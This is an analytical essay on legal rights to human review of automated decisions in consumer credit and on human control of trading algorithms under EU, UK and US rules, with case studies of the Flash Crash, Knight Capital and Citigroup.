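Two German rules are relevant to the quality of the review. Bank staff who work on consumer loans must have adequate knowledge and skills, and the pay of those who assess creditworthiness may not depend on how many applications they approve. The pay rule removes an incentive to lend recklessly, but it does not protect an employee whose manager treats every departure from the score as a mistake.

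Regulators can fine a lender that fails to tell borrowers about their right. The new list of offences does not mention lenders that inform borrowers correctly but review their cases badly. Consumer organisations can seek an injunction against such lenders, because the same law added these provisions to the list of rules that can be enforced that way.

### Section 37a and the data a score may use

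The law also added section 37a to Germany's data protection act, in force since the same day. The section replaces the credit-scoring provision that the Wiesbaden court had doubted, and is meant to use Article 22's exception for decisions that national law authorises.

It lifts the ban for two kinds of score. One predicts a person's future behaviour so that a company can decide whether to begin, continue or end a contract with them. The other is a credit agency's estimate of someone's ability and willingness to pay, if the agency includes information about debts. In return, the score may not use:

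- special category data
- the person's age, gender or name, or data from their use of social networks
- payments into and out of their bank accounts
- their address

The score may not be about a minor, and a scientifically recognised statistical method must show that the data are relevant. Of the four characteristics in the Finnish points system, only mother tongue might be allowed.

A credit agency also faces limits on which unpaid debts it can include. It can normally count an ordinary shop bill only if the customer has not disputed it and the shop has sent two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and warned the customer that an agency might take the debt into account. If the woman had objected to the shop's claim at the time, the agency would normally have had to leave it out.

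The old provision allowed a score to use addresses as long as it did not rest on them exclusively. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) explains the change. The parliamentary committee thought that addresses carry a risk of discrimination and that companies could get round the old rule by adding another piece of data. Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom (2026), objected to a ban without exceptions and argued that the draft did not provide legal certainty. Companies may still compare addresses to detect fraud, which the committee treated as a separate purpose.

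People can ask the company that calculates their score what data and criteria it used, how much weight the most influential ones had, what the score means, and who received it. The company must keep this information for a year. People can also contest a decision based on the score, state their view, and have a human decide. The consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband called these three rights essential in *Faires und transparentes Bonitäts-Scoring gesetzlich verankern*, its comment on an earlier draft.

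The committee expected few people to use them. It assumed that consumers make eight million enquiries a year to the companies concerned, that 5 per cent receive something other than a positive report, and that 5 per cent of those contest it, which makes 20,000 challenges. At 15 minutes each, they would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time employees for the whole country, and cost 170,000 euros. The committee called its figures very rough, but the 15 minutes have to cover collecting the data and writing the reply as well as thinking about the case, which suggests that the committee had simple corrections in mind.

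### The data protection authorities' reading

Germany's data protection authorities regard section 37a as an exception to Article 22, so its conditions, including the list of forbidden data, apply directly only to companies that use the exception. They took this position six days after the section took effect, in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). They rejected treating the list as a general rule for credit scores, although it looks like one when read on its own. In their view, a national law that decided which data companies may process in general would conflict with EU law.

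A lender that lets software decide alone under section 37a may not use addresses at all, but the section does not directly apply if an employee makes the final decision. This creates an odd incentive to involve an employee, because doing so would remove a protection against a questionable kind of data.

The authorities narrowed this gap without closing it. Every score needs an ordinary legal ground under the GDPR, whether or not a human decides. A company that relies on its legitimate interests must weigh them against the applicant's, and the authorities expect it to consider the reasons behind the lists in section 37a when it does so. If it relies on a contract or a legal duty, it must take the lists into account when it assesses whether it needs the data. A lender with human reviewers can therefore still argue for using addresses, but from a weak position. Courts may disagree with the authorities.

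The authorities' four points contain no similar expectation for companies that rely on consent. In the committee, the opposition party AfD had predicted that borrowers would consent to the use of more data to get better terms. This is a serious objection to the section, although the AfD used it to argue against restricting scores. A borrower who needs the loan can hardly refuse. But account data may help someone with a steady income and no credit history, and a complete ban would prevent them from using it.

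### Reaching a person instead of a chatbot

Since 19 June 2026, EU consumers who buy financial services at a distance have also had a right to deal with a human, even before anyone has made a decision about them. The right comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) and applies when they deal with a company through a fully automated online interface, such as a chatbot or an automated adviser. According to Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance*, consumers can use it before they enter the contract and, where justifiable, afterwards. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) describes Ireland's version as letting people speak to a person instead of an AI chatbot.

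The purpose is to help customers understand how a contract would affect their finances, according to the European Parliament's summary. Someone opening a savings account could ask a bank employee what happens if she needs the money early. If the bank's software then rejects her application, this directive does not oblige the employee to reconsider it, so she would have to rely on Article 22.

The right may also apply to automated investment advice less often than it appears to. Investment Officer's *EU raises the bar for online investment services* lists firms that rely heavily on such advice among those most affected, and the directive's introductory recitals mention it too. But under another recital, the directive's rules on explanations, which include this right, do not apply where a more specific EU law has its own. The recital gives the laws on investments, mortgages and insurance distribution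 as examples. On that reading, a customer who buys shares through an automated adviser might have no right to a human under this directive, because investment law already sets out what firms must explain. The right would then apply only to products that other EU laws' explanation rules do not cover.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. From December 2027, lenders that use these high-risk systems will have duties of human oversight, whether or not a customer requests it. When the classification was still a proposal, Global Relay, a compliance publisher, linked it to the concerns about AI that led to the borrower's right to human intervention. The fraud exception matters to customers whose accounts a bank closes on suspicion. These customers have a stronger claim to individual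 treatment than most loan applicants.

### Reasons without a human in the United States

American law has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s, but it does not entitle applicants to a human decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that gives the specific main reasons or says that the applicant can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

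These duties apply whether a clerk or a program refused the loan, so American applicants have long had a protection that Article 22 gives only to people facing solely automated decisions. The woman's notice would probably mention a late payment, and she could send her receipt to the credit agency. But even if the agency corrected the entry, the lender would not have to reopen her application. She would have to apply again, and the same software could decide the new application.

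| Law | When it applies | Explanation | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a serious decision | Yes | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A credit assessment involves automated processing | Yes, from the lender | On request |
| Germany, section 37a | Software alone decides from a score that meets the section's conditions | Yes, from whoever calculates the score | On request |
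| US credit law | A lender refuses credit | Yes, the main reasons | No |

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance, said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex to explain. The main changes since then concern discrimination. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. In July the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining banks for disparate impact. In November the Bureau proposed removing liability for disparate impact from Regulation B.

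None of these steps abolished the adverse action notice, which Congress wrote into the statute, so American borrowers keep that individual protection. But they lose part of their collective protection, because the new policy gives regulators less reason to look for patterns across many applicants, which one person's notice cannot reveal.

### What happens when software replaces loan officers

Research on lending compares human and automated decisions more directly than most evidence on human review does. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment in which an American car lender randomly assigned loan applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had 6.8 per cent lower default rates. Its advantage was greatest on complex and risky loans, and where underwriters' interests were most likely to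 conflict with the lender's.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that software can underwrite better for the lender. But profit is a poor measure of what borrowers gain, because a lender can also earn more by charging them more. The underwriters were doing routine work, so the experiment does not show how well they would have handled a complaint with new documents.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues examined mortgage interest rates in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022). The government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee many American mortgages for a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The guarantee protects the lender against default, so differences in interest rates between borrowers with the same score and loan-to-value ratio should not reflect credit risk. Black and Latino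 borrowers still paid more, in total over 450 million dollars a year across these loans and a second, government-insured group.

Online lenders had similar gaps to traditional lenders on the guaranteed loans and smaller gaps on the government-insured ones. A 2019 version of the research was more favourable to them, estimating that they discriminated 40 per cent less than face-to-face lenders. Removing the loan officer seems to reduce unequal pricing in some markets but not in others. Software can learn to charge more to people who are unlikely to shop around, even without data on their race.

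The evidence on access to credit favours automation more. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the US government supported small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders chose whom to serve but bore no credit risk. Black-owned businesses were about 12 percentage points more likely than comparable firms to get their loan from an online lender, and the difference was larger in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned businesses.

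Part of the improvement came from cheaper processing, which made small loans worthwhile, and part from removing biased human decisions. The setting was unusual because the lender bore no credit risk and so had little to predict. An ordinary bank that automates also has to estimate who will repay, and its model may learn from past discrimination.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) comes closest to testing human intervention. In its experiment, the participating companies, which sell to other businesses on credit, all received a model's assessment of their customers. A randomly chosen group could also adjust the model's output with a slider, and that group had better credit outcomes than the others. These companies may have had information about their customers that the model lacked, such as a dispute over a delivery. A bank employee who has never met an online applicant does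 not start with such information.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues gave several language models loan applications based on real ones and varied the applicant's race and credit score. On average, a Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher than an otherwise identical white applicant to have the same chance of approval. Telling the models to use no bias almost eliminated the gap in approvals. Current models may behave differently, but the experiment is still a reason not to have a language model conduct the review, since it could introduce a bias that a simple scoring formula did not have.

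### What a borrower gains by asking

A borrower who asks a human to review the same data has little reason to expect a more accurate decision. The car loan experiment suggests that a human underwriter would, on average, judge her risk less accurately than the algorithm. But she asks only after a refusal, so the review can hardly leave her worse off, and an overly generous reviewer may give her a loan. The lender bears the cost of that mistake first, and she bears it later if she cannot repay.

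Her chances improve if she brings information the software did not have. The slider experiment supports this indirectly. A receipt is better evidence than a business contact's general impression. A borrower who suspects racial bias has a harder time deciding whether to request a review, because the reviewer may be more biased than the model. Given this uncertainty, review on request is better than requiring a loan officer in every decision, since applicants the software accepts never have to deal with one.

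None of these studies observed a consumer who contested a refusal with new evidence. Two of them concerned credit for businesses, and all of them took place in the United States, where lenders do not have to review a contested refusal. The new European rules could fill this gap if lenders kept a record of the loans they grant after a review. For example, the lender that earns 50 euros on a repaid loan and loses 950 on a default refuses anyone with a risk above 5 per cent. If its reviewers reverse 1,000 refusals and 40 of those borrowers default, the lender gains 10,000 euros and the reviewers have found good customers whom the software missed. If 70 default, it loses 20,000 euros. In either case, the lender would still not know how many good payers its reviewers turned away a second time.

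## Whether the right reaches algorithmic trading

Like a lender's scoring model, a trading program turns data into a number and acts on it. But the number usually describes a price rather than a person, so a right designed for people like loan applicants fits trading badly.

### From market data to an order

Suppose a program manages shares trading at about 20 euros. It reads market data, mainly the prices and quantities in others' offers to buy and sell, and calculates a signal, such as a forecast of the next price change. If it forecasts a fall of 6 cents a share and selling costs 2 cents a share, selling 500 shares now would leave the owner 500 × (0.06 − 0.02) = 20 euros better off on average. The program therefore sends the exchange an order to sell 500 shares for at least 19.98 euros each. It may later change the price or quantity, or cancel the order, as Cliff explains in *Regulatory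 scrutiny of algorithmic trading systems* (2011).

An execution algorithm places orders after someone has decided what to trade. A large order can move the price against the trader, so the algorithm splits it into smaller ones. Martins Pereira (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, gives the example of buying 600 shares in lots of 50, one every ten minutes for two hours. Martins Pereira classifies the trading as manual if a trader types in each order by hand, even if algorithms chose the shares and the timetable.

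Under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms and markets, trading is algorithmic if a computer determines individual terms of an order with limited or no human intervention. The trading still counts as algorithmic if a trader authorises the orders, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, doesn't cover a loan decision if a human properly considers the application. The difference makes sense because the trading rules address the risks of a badly set order, which a trader's approval doesn't remove.

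A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share at the same time, and earns the difference. With the share at 20 euros, its algorithm might offer to buy at 19.99 and sell at 20.01. If it ends up with more shares than it wants, it lowers both prices to attract buyers and put off sellers. One method, which the consultancy guide iason's *Algorithmic Trading* (2026) lists, is the Avellaneda–Stoikov model. In its basic form, the algorithm centres its two prices on

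r = s − qγσ²(T − t),

where s is the market price, q the number of shares the firm holds, γ its aversion to risk, σ the volatility of the price and T − t the time left to trade. If γσ²(T − t) is 0.00002 and the firm holds 500 shares, r is 19.99, and the two prices drop to 19.98 and 20.00. Nothing in the formula describes whoever is on the other side of the trade.

High-frequency trading is defined by speed rather than purpose, so a high-frequency trader may well be a market maker. According to *HFT stylized facts*, these traders put their computers close to the exchange's and aim to react within a few microseconds (millionths of a second). A program that takes five microseconds could react 200,000 times in one second, which is hardly enough time for a person to read an order.

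Algorithms now account for much of the trading in large markets, though estimates vary with the market and the definition. Business Standard's *Trading with machine* reports that they accounted for about 54 per cent of cash share trades by value on the National Stock Exchange of India at the end of February 2025. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* gives estimates from about 2022 of 60 to 73 per cent for US shares and 40 to 50 per cent for European ones. ESMA now regards professional trading without algorithms as an exception.

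High-frequency trading is a narrower category than algorithmic trading. CMS's *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (2014) reports an ESMA estimate that it made up 24 to 43 per cent of the value traded in a sample of EU shares in May 2013, depending on the method. More recently, the AMF, France's financial markets regulator, found that high-frequency traders were still the predominant participants in French shares during continuous trading.

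These percentages don't measure how often software decides what to trade. If a fund manager chooses to sell a holding and an algorithm only splits up the order, the whole sale still counts as algorithmic.

### One order to sell 500 shares

Article 22 applies only to decisions about a person that software makes alone and that seriously affect that person. The literatures on this right and on trading algorithms have developed largely separately, and neither offers a ready test of whether a market order meets these conditions. The answer therefore has to be inferred from the article's wording and the cases on credit and platform work.

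The order to sell 500 shares fails two of the three conditions. It can easily meet the one about software, because no human has to see the order before it reaches the exchange.

The decision is about shares, and the exchange matched the order with a suitable offer. On an anonymous exchange the program can't identify the buyer, which is often a company and so has no rights under Article 22. Banks alone accounted for nearly 63 per cent of the amount traded in French shares in 2024, according to the AMF. Banks also trade for clients, so some of those trades may be for a person, but the seller's software has no data about that person.

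Some markets are less anonymous. BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025) describes currency platforms where customers identify themselves and ask dealers for a price. If a dealer's software profiled a private customer and offered her a worse price as a result, that would be a decision about her, and the dispute would be about whether the price difference was large enough to matter.

An ordinary order affects other people through prices. The buyer of the 500 shares agreed to the price. If the sale moves the price down by one cent, another shareholder with 1,000 shares loses 10 euros on paper, and the rest lose in proportion. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at the combined effect of many small decisions when it considered how Uber matches drivers with passengers. But those decisions came from one company and concerned the same drivers, whereas a shareholder's gains and losses come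 from the orders of many firms, none of which made a decision about her.

The owner of the 500 shares has a better claim if the program manages her savings. The service may have chosen her portfolio based on her answers about her income and attitude to risk, and that choice could be a significant decision about her. A single sale that follows from it would rarely be one, and she is paying the service to make such sales.

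### When a broker's software decides about a client

Brokers also use software for decisions that are much more like refusing a loan. How Article 22 applies to these decisions is again an inference, mainly from the SCHUFA and Uber cases.

**Automatic liquidation.** A retail client deposits 1,000 euros and takes a 20,000-euro position in a share index, so each 1 per cent fall costs her 200 euros. For contracts for difference, a common product of this kind, regulators in the EU require brokers to start closing a retail client's positions once her account falls below half the required deposit. Here that happens after the index falls about 2.5 per cent, when she has lost about 500 euros. The software then closes the position, and she gains nothing if the index recovers that afternoon.

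A broker's software plausibly falls under Article 22 when it acts alone on an identified client's account and ends a contract, because ending a contract is a legal effect. Article 22 can cover a decision made without profiling, so it could apply even if the broker replies that it applied a formula and judged nobody.

The broker would argue that automation is necessary for the contract, and its argument is stronger than most lenders'. If the same fall takes 5,000 clients below the limit, 20 employees spending two minutes on each account would need more than eight hours to review them all. A further fall of 2.5 per cent in that time would wipe out what this client has left. After that the broker bears the loss, because retail clients in the EU cannot lose more on these contracts than their account holds. The broker could also argue that the regulators' rules authorise automatic closure, but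 the exception for decisions authorised by law requires that law to contain suitable safeguards, and a rule about when to close a position may not contain any.

Under the contract exception, she could still demand human intervention afterwards. A reviewer might find that the broker used a false price or overlooked a deposit, and could restore the position or compensate her. The reviewer shouldn't reopen a position just because the market recovered. Only clients whose markets had recovered would ask, so the broker would be giving them a second chance at its own expense.

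**Frozen and closed accounts.** A freeze for suspected fraud is closer to the case of the Uber drivers, because it rests on an accusation about something the client has done. It plausibly qualifies if she can't reach a substantial part of her savings. The broker could justify an automated freeze under the contract, or under laws against fraud and money laundering if they authorise the decision. If the client holds 10,000 euros in shares that fall by 4 per cent while she waits for an employee to review the freeze, she loses 400 euros, a loss she might have avoided by selling. But if a thief has her password, he could take everything while the broker waits for a human to approve a freeze. It therefore makes sense for software to freeze the account and for a human to review it soon afterwards. Where the suspicion allows, the broker could also let her sell her shares but hold the proceeds.

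Closing the account permanently is less urgent, because the freeze has already stopped the money from leaving. The broker would struggle to show that it needs software to close the account without human involvement. A client whose account may be closed therefore has a stronger claim to a human decision beforehand than one whose position the software is about to liquidate.

When an automatic check blocks an order because it is too large, the client can usually enter a smaller one, so the effect is slight. Rejecting her application for an account, or barring her from leveraged products because of her answers to a questionnaire, is more clearly a decision about her. Losing a chance to speculate may not be serious enough for Article 22, although being unable to invest for retirement might be. The contract exception is weaker for these refusals than for liquidation, because most applicants can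 wait a day for an employee to decide. A client whose order to sell falling shares is blocked can't wait that long, so the broker needs someone who can lift the block immediately.

### Which reasons apply to a market

The arguments from dignity and participation give the buyer of the 500 shares a very weak claim to a human decision. The program hasn't ranked or judged the buyer, who took part by choosing to trade at that price. The seller doesn't owe the buyer reasons either, since people are free to sell shares merely because they want the money.

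Harm to third parties is more relevant. Allen (2020), in *Driverless Finance*, compares the public to bystanders near a driverless car. People can lose their jobs in a financial crisis even if they have never owned a share. She argues that algorithms add speed and complexity, which can make the financial system more fragile, and that firms relying on a few algorithms may all react alike. The IMF's *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives her some support, warning that liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, may be "flighty" under stress. Allen's article is deliberately one-sided, to balance writing about the benefits of financial technology, and she acknowledges that the newer business models had not yet been through a crisis.

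An individual right would do little for these bystanders. Someone who lost her job wouldn't know which of millions of orders to contest, and the buyers would already own the shares. If every member of the public could instead insist on human approval before a trade, one objection could delay trading for everyone.

Article 22's exception for consent also fits trading poorly. It lets a borrower agree to an automated decision, which is reasonable because she bears most of the consequences. But a trading firm and its client can't accept the risk of a market crash on behalf of everyone else.

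A duty to the market fits this kind of harm better. The firm owes the duty to the public, must comply before anyone complains, and can't avoid it by getting a client's consent. A regulator can enforce it without identifying a victim. The duty has to fall on the firm because, as Cliff points out, fines and prison don't deter a program. The duty doesn't require a human to approve each order. Allen suggests, for example, that regulators could approve financial algorithms before firms use them, which would put human judgment at the design stage rather than in each case.

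### Savers and pension holders

One objection is that savers have an interest in a human deciding what happens to their money. A pension fund member may have no say in how the fund trades and no easy way to leave, and poor trading could cost her more than a refused loan would. Allen's concern for people who bear the costs of automated finance lends this view some support, but a saver's right to a human decision is an inference from that concern.

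Figures from India seem to support the objection, but they don't show that algorithms caused individuals' losses. According to TaxGuru, individuals had gross losses of about 720 billion rupees from trading derivatives in the 2025–26 financial year, while algorithmic traders made 99 per cent of the profits earned by foreign investors and firms trading with their own money. About 59 per cent of turnover in index options was in contracts that expired the same day, which are very risky whoever is on the other side of the trade. These individuals had also chosen to trade, unlike most pension fund members.

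In *Human vs. Machine*, Liaudinskas compared professional day-traders with algorithms on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange. The humans tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost, which harmed their results. The algorithms showed almost no such tendency. The comparison gives savers little reason to want a human to place the orders, although managing a pension is very different from day-trading.

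Savers have a stronger interest in human judgment about the strategy behind the orders, including how much risk the fund takes and when to stop a program that is losing money. Lin (2014), in *Comments on the Cybersecurity Roundtable*, described many financial decision-makers as "cyborgs", part human and part machine, and warned of a new risk he called "too fast to save". At such speeds, people can exercise judgment mainly by setting limits in advance or stopping the program. The fund's managers owe that judgment to the members as a group. One member can reasonably ask them to justify the strategy, but she can't expect them to reverse the sale of 500 shares for her. The shares belonged to a fund that serves all its members, and somebody else has already bought them.

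## Human control of trading algorithms and responsibility for them

Regulators make the firm that runs a trading algorithm responsible for controlling it, because a right to contest a single market order would help almost nobody. In the EU this duty comes from Article 17 of MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018. Firms must test and monitor their trading systems, set limits on them, and prevent them from sending mistaken orders or adding to disorder in the market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out the details, and the UK kept it when it left the EU. The EU's AI Act adds little, because trading is not on its list of high-risk uses.

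The main American rule is the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether a person or a program produced the orders.

Neither set of rules requires a human to approve each order. People have to act at other points.

| Stage | EU and UK: MiFID II and RTS 6 | US: Market Access Rule |
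|---|---|---|
| Before trading | Staff test the algorithm and set limits, and a designated person authorises its use | The broker sets limits on credit, price and size |
| During trading | The trader and a separate risk team monitor orders and can cancel them | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades |
| After trading | The firm assesses its systems every year, and senior management approves the report | The broker reviews its controls every year, and its chief executive certifies them |

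### Approval and limits

Under Article 5 of RTS 6, a firm must have clear methods for developing and testing algorithms before it uses a new one or substantially updates an old one. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, reproduces the article in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*. Someone designated by senior management must then authorise the algorithm. The firm must test it away from the live market and, at first, cap such things as the value of its orders and the number of exchanges it uses. The firm must also check that its systems could cope with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the past six months.

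The person who authorises an algorithm approves thousands of future orders at once, without knowing what any of them will be. In Huq's terms, this is like setting a speed limit. The approver can judge only how the program behaves in general and how much damage it could do.

Pre-trade controls then automatically check each order against the firm's limits and block it before it reaches the market if, for example, its price is too far from the current one or its value is too high. Suppose a firm caps orders at 50,000 euros. An order to sell 500 shares at about 20 euros is worth about 10,000 euros and goes through. If a fault turns 500 into 500,000, the order is worth about 10 million euros and the control blocks it. But an order for 2,000 shares, worth about 40,000 euros, would pass even if the program should have sold 500.

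A program can also do a lot of damage with small orders that are each within the limit. RTS 6 therefore requires a control that counts repeated executions of the same strategy and disables the algorithm after a set number. Only a designated member of staff can switch it back on.

The firm can still submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk team must check the order, and a designated person must authorise it. This is the only point where the European rules require a person to approve an individual order. The requirement makes sense here because blocked orders are few and already look suspicious.

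The Market Access Rule also requires automatic blocks, including on orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself. Before the rule, some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange in the broker's name without checking them. The rule has no equivalent of the European approval for each new algorithm. However, FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms to pass an exam and register as securities traders.

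### Monitoring and the kill switch

The European Commission requires the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk team independent of that trader to monitor it while it is trading. They must receive real-time alerts within five seconds of any sign of disorderly trading or breach of the firm's limits. A high-frequency program could react a million times in those five seconds, so the alerts can only limit damage that the automatic controls have failed to prevent.

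The staff can then use a kill switch. Under Article 12 of RTS 6, the European Commission requires every firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it connects to. To cancel only the faulty ones, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from.

A kill switch doesn't reverse completed trades. If a faulty program has bought a million shares, the firm still owns them after it presses the switch, and somebody has to decide how to sell them. Pressing the switch can also harm other traders, because a market maker that cancels all its orders stops offering to buy, perhaps when sellers most need a buyer.

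### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered nearly as fast. The staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash that September. At 2.32 pm a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The investor had set its execution algorithm to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

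Under that rule, the algorithm would aim to sell 4,500 contracts in the next minute if 50,000 had changed hands in the last one, and 9,000 if 100,000 had. High-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth that afternoon, so heavy trading did not mean there were plenty of buyers, as it usually does. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster into a falling market and finished in about 20 minutes. The same investor had earlier taken more than five hours over a sale of that size, using manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time.

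At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers came back. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, though we can't know what would have happened without it. Five seconds is too short for people to find out what is wrong and agree on a response, so the useful human decision was the earlier one to install the safeguard.

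The pause didn't apply to individual shares, which kept falling. Many firms' systems had stopped automatically so that staff could decide whether it was safe to continue. Some firms returned with less generous prices and others withdrew. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes before, some of them at a cent or less. Each firm had good reason to be careful, but stopping all at once made the fall worse. A rule requiring every firm to have a person check before it resumes trading could have the same effect.

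Regulators responded with more circuit breakers, which are rules that halt trading after a large price movement. The market-wide breaker at the time required a fall of 10 per cent and had not been triggered. The current one halts all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, except late in the afternoon. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. A separate mechanism pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. In Europe, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have their own mechanisms for managing volatility and policies on suspending members' access.

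Badly chosen thresholds can themselves cause trouble. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after share prices fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after they fell 7 per cent. Because the thresholds were so close, investors had reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before the second stopped them from selling. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the scheme. The American circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened each time.

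### Knight Capital

The case of Knight Capital, a large American broker, is the clearest evidence that people can't review orders one at a time. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software for routing orders, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a signal that had once activated that code.

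On 1 August 2012 the signal activated the old code again. The code split customers' orders into smaller ones but no longer registered when it had bought or sold enough, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It bought about 3.5 billion dollars of shares it hadn't meant to buy, sold about 3.15 billion dollars of shares it didn't own, and lost over 460 million dollars.

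Four million trades in 2,700 seconds is about 1,500 a second. If a person spent ten seconds checking each trade, keeping up would have required about 15,000 people working at the same time. Every order would also have waited at least ten seconds, long enough for its price to be out of date.

Those millions of trades came from only 212 customer orders. At ten seconds each, one employee could have read all 212 in about 35 minutes. The employee would have approved them all, because there was nothing wrong with the orders and the fault arose afterwards, in the software that carried them out.

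People had chances to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 internal emails that mentioned an error in the router. Staff didn't act on them, because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and employees didn't generally read them when they arrived. The firm's main tool for monitoring its positions gave no automatic warnings, so someone had to watch it. Once staff saw the problem, they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too.

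Knight even had a suitable limit of 2 million dollars on the positions in the account that collected the unwanted trades, but it hadn't connected this limit to any control that could stop trading. The account's final positions, bought and sold, totaled 6.65 billion dollars. If they grew evenly during the incident, they grew by about 2.5 million dollars a second, so the account passed its limit in less than a second.

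The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule. It also found fault with the chief executive's annual certification, which didn't state that Knight's controls complied with the rule. The certification did not reveal that one of the firm's limits wasn't working.

### Citigroup

At Citigroup in London, by contrast, a person made the original mistake, according to notices published in May 2024 by the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks. On 2 May 2022, a trader who wanted to sell a basket of shares worth 58 million dollars entered that figure in the quantity field instead of the value field, creating a basket worth 444 billion dollars.

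The firm's controls blocked 255 billion dollars of the order. The remaining 189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold 1.4 billion dollars of shares on European exchanges, and some share indices had dropped briefly.

The trader had seen and overridden a pop-up warning that contained 711 messages. Only 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss the pop-up without viewing the rest. Reading all 711 at two seconds each would have taken nearly 24 minutes. A person was in the loop with the authority to stop the order, but the design made it easy to approve the order without noticing its size.

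A fixed limit on basket size would have worked better than the warnings. The basket was more than 7,000 times its intended size, so even a generous limit would have blocked all of it. The regulators criticised Citigroup for having no such block and fined it about £61.6 million in total. In January 2024, ESMA began a joint review with national regulators of how firms use pre-trade controls, partly because of the 2022 crash.

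The trader at Citigroup did cancel the order, and staff at Knight eventually stopped the orders there. In both cases people were much better at stopping an obviously malfunctioning algorithm than at approving its orders beforehand, but they were too slow to prevent large losses.

### Review after the trade

RTS 6 also requires firms to review what their algorithms did. According to the European Commission, firms must carry out an annual self-assessment and use automated surveillance to detect market manipulation. The firm's risk team writes a report on its systems, internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. High-frequency traders must keep records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, in exact time sequence so that an investigator can reconstruct what happened.

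These reviews depend on people who understand the software. The FCA examined a group of firms that trade with their own money and reported in August 2025 that their controls had generally improved. But it found weaknesses in some firms' self-assessments and in some compliance staff's technical knowledge.

The nearest equivalent to a refused borrower's right to human review is a request to cancel a trade. In the United States, a firm that thinks it traded at an obviously wrong price can ask the exchange to review the trade, normally within 30 minutes. The exchange compares the price with a reference price and doesn't consider whether the firm deserves sympathy, because the other side would lose the trade too. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled trades that were at least 60 per cent away from earlier prices. After Knight's error, they cancelled trades in only six stocks, and the firm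 bore its losses on the rest.

### Naming a responsible person

A firm can pay a fine and carry on, and the managers who chose the algorithm may suffer no consequences. Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, propose putting "the human in the loop" by making individual managers responsible for a firm's AI. They use the phrase differently from most writers on automated decisions, to mean a person who answers for the system as a whole rather than one who approves each output.

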